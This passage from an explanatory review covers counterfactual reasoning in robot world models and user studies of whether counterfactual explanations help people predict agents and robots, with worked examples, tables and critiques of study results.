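1. **Abduction** works out the hidden conditions from what happened. If we assume that a slippery table adds a fixed distance to every push, it added 6 cm here.
2. **Intervention** replaces the action and leaves the hidden conditions alone. The push becomes 10 cm and the extra distance stays at 6 cm.
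3. **Prediction** runs the model forward. The cup would have travelled 16 cm.

The answer depends on the assumption in the first step. If the table instead multiplies the effect of every push, the factor was 26/20 = 1.3 and the cup would have travelled 13 cm. Both assumptions fit the recorded run perfectly. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes abduction as underdetermined because several hidden situations can explain the same observations.

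### Why more data does not settle it

More recordings sometimes help identify the right assumption, but no number of them can do so in general, because each run shows the result of only one action.

Suppose a robot can grip a cup from the side or from above. Over many comparable runs, the side grip succeeds 60% of the time and the top grip 80%. The robot has just failed with the side grip. Would the top grip have worked on that run? The table shows three possibilities for 100 situations, each matching the data.

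| In 100 situations | Failures overlap as much as possible | Failures are independent | Failures never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both grips succeed | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| Only the top grip succeeds | 20 | 32 | 40 |
| Only the side grip succeeds | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Both grips fail | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Side-grip failures that switching would rescue | 50% | 80% | 100% |

In every column, the side grip succeeds 60 times and the top grip 80 times. Switching to the top grip would therefore have prevented between 50% and 100% of the failures, and might have caused up to 20 of the 60 successful runs to fail. A million more runs would measure the two success rates more precisely but wouldn't show which column is right. An ordinary world model that draws new random events for each grip would give the middle column, but only because it treats the two sets of failures as unrelated.

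Recording more about each situation can narrow the range. Suppose half the cups are wet, and both grips always succeed with dry ones. With wet cups, the side grip succeeds 20% of the time and the top grip 60%, so the overall rates are still 60% and 80%. All the failures involve wet cups, and switching to the top grip would have prevented between 50% and 75% of the side grip's failures. The remaining uncertainty comes from conditions that nobody recorded.

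Reusing a model's random numbers doesn't remove the ambiguity either. A video generator may turn the random number 0.3 into a slight slip when the robot grips from the side, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that 0.3 also produces a slight slip when it grips from above. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that relabeling the random numbers separately for each action can change the counterfactual answers without changing any prediction about recorded data. Any counterfactual answer about a single run must therefore rely on something beyond the recordings, such as pairs of runs under the same hidden conditions or an assumption about the physics.

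### Inferring mass, friction and contacts

*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a world model for robot manipulation that builds in assumptions about the physics. The model first infers hidden properties, such as the objects' mass and friction, along with the random disturbance in the recorded run. It then holds these fixed and predicts the outcome of each alternative action.

The main addition is a graph of contacts that the model rebuilds for every action. If the gripper pushed a red block into a blue one, the graph has a link from the gripper to the red block and another from the red block to the blue one, each with a strength. If the robot had lifted the red block instead, the first link would become a grasp and the second might disappear. The masses and friction stay the same. An object that neither action would affect keeps its recorded position, so the model cannot introduce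 errors in that position.

Using the same hidden conditions for both actions also makes comparisons more precise. If the model tests two plans in M imagined situations, the variance of their estimated difference is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / M

σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two plans' returns, and ρ is the correlation between those returns across situations. Testing the plans in unrelated situations removes the last term of the numerator. If σ₁ and σ₂ are equal, sharing the situations therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ. With standard deviations of 10 and a target error of 0.5, unrelated situations require 800 runs of each plan. If ρ is 0.9, shared ones require only 80. The saving should be greatest for similar plans, since a heavy or slippery object affects both in much the same way.

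Comparing plans in shared situations gives a more precise estimate of their average difference, which ordinary data can determine. Shared situations also have a second use, which depends on the assumptions being right. In Yang and colleagues' method, the robot switches plans only if switching would rarely have made things worse in the same situation. For the two grips, the risk that switching makes things worse is 0% in the first column of the table and 20% in the last. A robot with a 5% limit would therefore switch in the first case but not in the last, although the recorded data are identical.

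The training includes a check on the inferred conditions. The model predicts the result of another action, infers the hidden conditions again from that prediction, and uses them to return to the recorded result. This can catch a model that fails to separate the action from the conditions, but it doesn't prove that the model has correctly matched the outcomes of the two actions. For example, one model might predict that a cup that overshoots by 2 cm under one action would also overshoot by 2 cm under the other, while a second model predicts that it would fall short by 2 cm. Both models would pass the check.

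*WhatIf* contains proofs and a plan for experiments in simulators, but no measured results from simulators or physical robots. Nobody has therefore shown that the method recovers mass and friction accurately enough in practice.

### Learning to edit what happened

Another option is to train a model on the counterfactual task itself. *Look Back* describes two ways. If a simulator can repeat a run with the same random events and a different action, a model can learn from such pairs of runs to turn one result into the other. Without pairs, one can train an ordinary diffusion world model and run it backwards to recover the noise from which it would have produced the recorded frame. The model then generates a new frame from the same noise with a different action.

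Editing a recording can be easier than predicting a new future. In the dinosaur game, an ordinary world model has to predict which obstacle comes next, while an editing model can copy the obstacle from the recording and change only the dinosaur. In predictions of what would have happened if the dinosaur had jumped, the error in the obstacles was 2.3 for the editing model and 9.6 for the ordinary one. An agent trained with the editing model hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for one trained with the ordinary model. The 7.9% figure varied so much between training runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points, that the size of the advantage is uncertain. The tests covered this game and simple decision problems, but no robot.

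A poor rule for matching outcomes across actions also does less harm in training an agent than in explaining a single run. The team proves that its training method remains correct on average with any such rule that fits the observed probabilities, so a poor one only makes learning noisier. But using a poor rule to explain why one cup fell can make the explanation false.

### When a disturbance carries over to another action

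*Counterfactual World Models* relies on a simpler assumption about physics and gives the clearest account of when it holds. Its world models are joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which predict a compact list of image features instead of an image. They learn only from ordinary recordings. To answer a counterfactual question, the method makes two predictions and corrects them with what actually happened:

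counterfactual outcome = observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the actual action

For the cup that slid 26 cm, suppose the model predicts 20 cm for the actual push and 10 cm for the gentler one. The estimate for the gentler push is then 26 + 10 − 20 = 16 cm. This is correct if the slippery surface adds 6 cm to every slide, but if it multiplies every slide by 1.3, the correct distance is 13 cm. The method works when changing the action has about the same effect whatever the hidden disturbance was. The table lists the main conditions, with examples from the paper.

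| Condition | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The disturbance adds a force of its own and does not scale the command. | A current pushing a boat, an unknown load on an arm | A worn motor, braking on ice |
| No contact or motor limit intervenes. | An arm moving freely | A pusher that may or may not touch a block |
| The time step is short enough. | Tens of commands a second | Long stretches of behaviour |
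| The recorded actions depended only on what the model can see. | An autopilot using the same camera | A skipper who feels the current and steers against it |
| The recordings include actions like the alternative. | Random use of the whole rudder range | An autopilot that never turns hard |

If the first three conditions hold, halving a short time step cuts the unexplained share of the disturbance's effect to about a quarter of its previous value. The team also proves that no method with the same information can guarantee a faster improvement in every such system.

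The corridor robot that slid on a wet floor resembles the paper's example of braking on ice. The wet floor changes the effect of the brakes, so adding the observed error to the predicted result of another braking command could give the wrong answer.

All the experiments used simulators, which could replay the same disturbance with a different action to show what would have happened. The tested actions were random, so the experiments did not explain any policy's decisions. The team scored the predictions by the share of variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that they explained. On four tasks, including moving a robot hand and transporting liquid, the corrected predictions explained 86–96%. The same models explained only 38–46% without the correction. Even a predictor with a perfect model of the simulator explained only about half when it had no information about what had happened on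 the run. For an underwater vehicle, the method reached 90–94% after the team collected sixteen times more data.

The correction also failed where expected. When the disturbance scaled the hand's commands, the correction did worse than always guessing the average result, while the uncorrected models still explained about 41%. In a task where a pusher may or may not touch a block, the correction did worse than ignoring the observed outcome, even with perfect average predictions. It also failed when applied directly to images, where adding and subtracting average images of a boat left a dark imprint and a blurred copy instead of moving the boat. The best results came from first converting the features into physical quantities such as angles and positions.

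The team also used the method to find, after an event, an action that would have reached a given goal. When they replayed the event, the chosen action worked in 35–69% of cases. A planner that had the true simulator but did not know the outcome succeeded in 14–23%. The correction applies to only one time step, and the team did not chain it over a whole run. It helped with later steps when the same fault persisted, but barely or not at all when each step brought a new disturbance.

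Anyone applying this to a physical robot would first need evidence that the disturbance carries over from one action to another. Ordinary logs can show signs of a problem, for instance if larger commands lead to more widely scattered results, but they cannot rule one out. The team suggests paired trials, in which two actions are tried while the same disturbance lasts. With a robot arm, one could attach a weight, run both commands several times, and repeat with other weights. If switching commands shifts the arm's final position by the same amount each time, the correction should work for that kind of load and those two commands.

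## Do these explanations help people predict an agent or a robot?

People may not learn anything about a robot from a counterfactual, even a correct one. To test whether they do, researchers have shown counterfactuals to volunteers and then set them a task, such as spotting a faulty agent or predicting what an agent will do next. Most of these studies used games or simulated driving, and the results are mixed. One study used a physical robot in a public building and found that adding counterfactual statements to an explanation did not help.

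### The argument from psychology

Someone who asks "Why did the robot turn left?" usually has an alternative in mind, such as going straight, and wants to know why that didn't happen. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) follow the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling the actual event the fact and the alternative the foil. They also cite Tim Miller, who concluded from a review of the social sciences that people typically give and prefer explanations that contrast what happened with an alternative. In work on social robots, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2024) point out that people also expect an explanation to give a few relevant causes instead of every possible one.

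Counterfactuals seem to suit both expectations. They describe a situation in which the foil happens, and a sparse counterfactual mentions only one or two changes. Huber and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that takes a detour. A person asked to explain the detour would probably say that the robot would have gone straight to its target if no worker had been in the way.

### Spotting a faulty agent

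Olson and colleagues reported the largest benefit so far. They used their image generator to explain two agents that play Space Invaders, a normal one and one that could not see its own ship. The agents' average scores were almost equal, and people could not identify the faulty agent by watching them play.

Sixty people without machine learning expertise watched a video of each of two agents, then said which one had a malfunction and which of four objects it could not see. They answered again after studying ten explanations for each agent. Half of the participants saw generated counterfactual frames, and the other half saw the most similar frames from recorded play in which the agent had acted differently.

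| | Generated frames | Recorded frames |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faulty agent before the explanations | 57% | 63% |
| Found it afterwards | 90% | 47% |
| Named the exact fault before the explanations | 0% | 0% |
| Named it afterwards | 60% | 17% |

The fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance, but the gap between 90% and 47% is much too large to be. Someone guessing both answers would identify the exact fault 12.5% of the time, so people learned very little from the recorded frames, many of which were very different from the originals.

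The participants had other help besides the frames. Each explanation highlighted the pixels that had changed, and people who saw generated frames most often said they had relied mainly on these highlights. Before answering again, participants also saw a chart of the objects they had judged each agent to be watching. The group that saw recorded frames had the same aids but did not improve.

The generated frames helped people even though Huber and colleagues later found that most frames from this method did not make the same two agents take the requested action. The ship never moved in any of the faulty agent's counterfactuals, and people correctly concluded that the agent was ignoring it. A single frame would probably have misled anyone who used it to predict when the agent would act differently. A good result on this task therefore doesn't show that the individual explanations are true.

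### Recognising an agent's strategy

Huber and colleagues set a harder task, using three Ms Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned the most for eating blue ghosts, one earned rewards only for power pills, and one earned a small reward for every step it survived. For each agent, participants saw five important moments from its play and chose up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. A correct answer earned one point, so the maximum score was 3.

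The 30 people who saw no counterfactuals scored 0.8 on average. The 28 who saw frames from the older method scored 1.18, and the 23 who saw frames from GANterfactual-RL scored 1.65. The effect size for GANterfactual-RL compared with no counterfactuals was 0.477. If we paired people from these two groups at random, the person who saw GANterfactual-RL frames would have the higher score about 48 percentage points more often than the lower one.

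The exclusions may have exaggerated this benefit. The team recruited 30 people for each group and excluded those who never looked at the counterfactuals, wrote nonsense or rushed. They excluded seven people from the GANterfactual-RL group and nobody from the group without counterfactuals, where the first rule could not apply. If all seven had been kept and had scored zero, the GANterfactual-RL group's average would still have been 1.27.

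Understanding the strategies better did not help people choose between the agents. Participants were asked which agent they would want to play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer, and the three groups did about equally well. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can earn very high rewards by eating blue ghosts, but people tend to assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

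### Predicting actions and preventing crashes

Gajcin and Dusparic tested prediction directly in the dragon world, comparing RACCER's reachable counterfactuals with those from GANterfactual-RL. They used one agent that preferred cheap routes and another that preferred fast ones. For each agent, participants studied ten situations with two counterfactuals each, then predicted its action in ten new situations without explanations.

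The 63 people who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals were right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the 58 who had seen the GAN's. The difference is statistically significant but is only about one more correct answer out of 20. The study had no group without counterfactuals, so we can't tell how much either kind helped. When participants chose which agent was better at keeping costs low or finishing quickly, they were right 53% of the time with RACCER and 59% with the GAN. That difference is not statistically significant, and guessing would give 50%.

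*ACTER* tested whether people could learn to diagnose failures. Sixty participants saw ten simulated car crashes with explanations. Half the participants were shown a sequence of actions that would have avoided each crash. The others were told which action to change but were given no alternative. Both groups then saw nine new crashes without explanations.

The two groups did almost equally well. They found the action to change in 42.6% and 42.2% of cases, and a way to prevent the crash in 17.0% and 18.5%. The counterfactuals may still have been useful for the crashes they explained, since each contained a working solution, but the test measured whether people could apply what they had learned to a different crash, with other cars in other places. *ACTER* suggests that counterfactuals alone may not convey enough about such long chains of events to non-experts.

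Amitai and colleagues showed people what would happen if an agent took a different action, rather than showing them altered states. Their videos of simulated driving show what the agent did, with a red outline marking where the car would have gone if the agent had taken its second-best action and then followed its policy. Participants had to work out which behaviours each of three agents valued more: driving fast, changing lanes or keeping to the right-hand lane. Some participants also saw bars showing how much of each kind of reward the agent expected from an action. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

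| | First study (115 people, one format each) | Second study (49 people, three formats each) |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent only | 31% | not tested |
| Alternative outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Alternative outcomes and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either format alone in both studies. The evidence for showing alternative outcomes on their own is weaker, because the paper reports no test of them against clips only and doesn't give the score expected from guessing. The videos show what each action leads to, but without the bars, people must infer which consequence mattered in the agent's choice. The two paths may also hardly differ, because the agent can often undo a single different action within a few steps.

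### A robot in a university entrance hall

In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà tested explanations on people interacting with a physical robot. They left an ARI robot unsupervised in the entrance hall of a university building for eight hours a day over four days. The robot tried to attract passers-by, and those who came over could take a short test on its tablet.

The robot followed hand-written rules rather than behaviour learned by reinforcement learning or from demonstrations. For each person it detected, it multiplied its confidence in the detection by an engagement score, which depended on the person's distance and gaze. It then waved at the person with the highest result, or greeted nobody in particular if that result was too low.

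Participants saw a picture of the moment when the robot made its last decision, with one of three kinds of text:

- The control group (30 people) saw only the decision, such as "I tried to get Person A to talk to me."
- The explanation group (31 people) also saw a reason, such as that Person A was looking at the robot.
- The counterfactual group (31 people) saw the decision, the reason and what the robot would have done otherwise, such as trying to get Person B to talk.

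The software generated these explanations by searching for a single factor that, if different, would have changed the decision. Participants then imagined another person, Bob, in the same scene and predicted what the robot would do if, for example, Bob were looking elsewhere. They could choose one of three answers or "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, so random guessing among the three answers would average −0.33.

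The average was 0.06 in the control group, 0.23 in the explanation group and 0.03 in the counterfactual group. Love and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people predict the robot, but adding counterfactual statements cancelled the benefit. They suggest that the extra text may have overloaded people. It may also have given a false impression of the robot's intentions, for instance that it wanted to talk to Person B and had settled for Person A.

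Both differences are statistically significant in their regressions, but this is hard to reconcile with the averages. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the difference of 0.20 between the last two groups has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.46. A simple comparison of the averages does not establish that the explanations helped or that the counterfactual statements did harm. It does make a large benefit from the counterfactual statements unlikely, since the largest gain within the margin is 0.26, or about 13 percentage points more correct answers if nobody chose "I don't know".

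### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Several of these studies also asked people what they thought of the explanations, and their opinions often didn't match their results.

| Task | Performance | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising Ms Pac-Man strategies | Best with GANterfactual-RL | No more satisfied than people without counterfactuals |
| Predicting actions in the dragon world | Slightly better with RACCER than with the GAN | RACCER rated more useful, detailed and complete |
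| Preventing car crashes | No better with counterfactuals | Counterfactuals rated more useful, detailed and actionable |
| Identifying driving preferences | Best with alternative outcomes and reward bars together | 53% ranked this combination last of three |

The crash study is the most worrying because people who saw counterfactuals were also significantly more confident that they understood the agent. Unjustified confidence could lead someone to stand in the wrong place near a physical robot.

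The same mismatch occurs with other kinds of explanation. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested four of them by asking 100 people which of four goals a Ms Pac-Man agent was pursuing. People were right 53% of the time with a video of similar moments from the agent's training, but only 29% of the time with a sentence describing its next action, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Yet they rated their understanding almost equally, at 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5. Those who felt "very confident" after reading the sentence were right only 21% of the time. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this reason that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation as well as what they think of it.

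Recent studies with robots show that many other things affect people's opinions. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), participants liked a robot that admitted its mistake and tried to correct it, and some mentioned its apology and the reason it gave. *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) found that people trusted a robot less when it gave a reason that sounded implausible for a robot, such as eating cookies with friends. A true explanation that sounds odd could have the same effect. *When to explain* (Love, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026), a field study of how robots explain their failures to older adults, found that preferences can also change with the situation.

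*Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) tracks people's actual and self-reported understanding of a robot separately, week by week. A design like this could also show whether people remember what an explanation taught them, which a single session can't.

### Whose question is it?

The psychological argument is about answering the question a person has in mind, and these experiments hardly test it because participants didn't choose the foil. In the Space Invaders study, the software picked the alternative action that required the largest change in its internal representation. Amitai and colleagues used the agent's second-best action, and Gajcin and Dusparic always explained when the agent would shoot or chop. If someone wonders why the agent did not move left, an explanation of when it would shoot may not answer their question.

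The entrance hall study is stronger evidence against longer explanations than against contrastive ones, so it fits the psychological research better than it first appears to. The explanation "Because they were looking at me" already implies that the robot would have acted differently if the person had been looking away. Stating this explicitly adds little about the cause and gives people more to read, when they prefer explanations that select a few causes.

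Whether an explanation helps also depends on the person's task. Someone choosing an agent to play a game needs to know which will score more, and counterfactuals did not help with that. An engineer repairing a robot needs to find the fault and can study hundreds of cases. The Space Invaders study comes closest to this task, but its participants were not engineers, and neither were the intended users in the other studies of agents. *ACTER* leaves open whether experts would benefit more. For repair, the most direct measure of an explanation is whether the robot improves. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a study with a physical Franka arm, designed to test whether explaining what the robot has not properly learned helps people give it better corrective demonstrations.

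A bystander deciding whether it is safe to walk past a robot has no time to read 20 explanations and a summary chart. A range, like the one for the corridor robot's noisy sensor, may be more useful to them than an exact threshold. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a study of 236 people, supports counterfactuals that give intervals, though it did not involve a robot.
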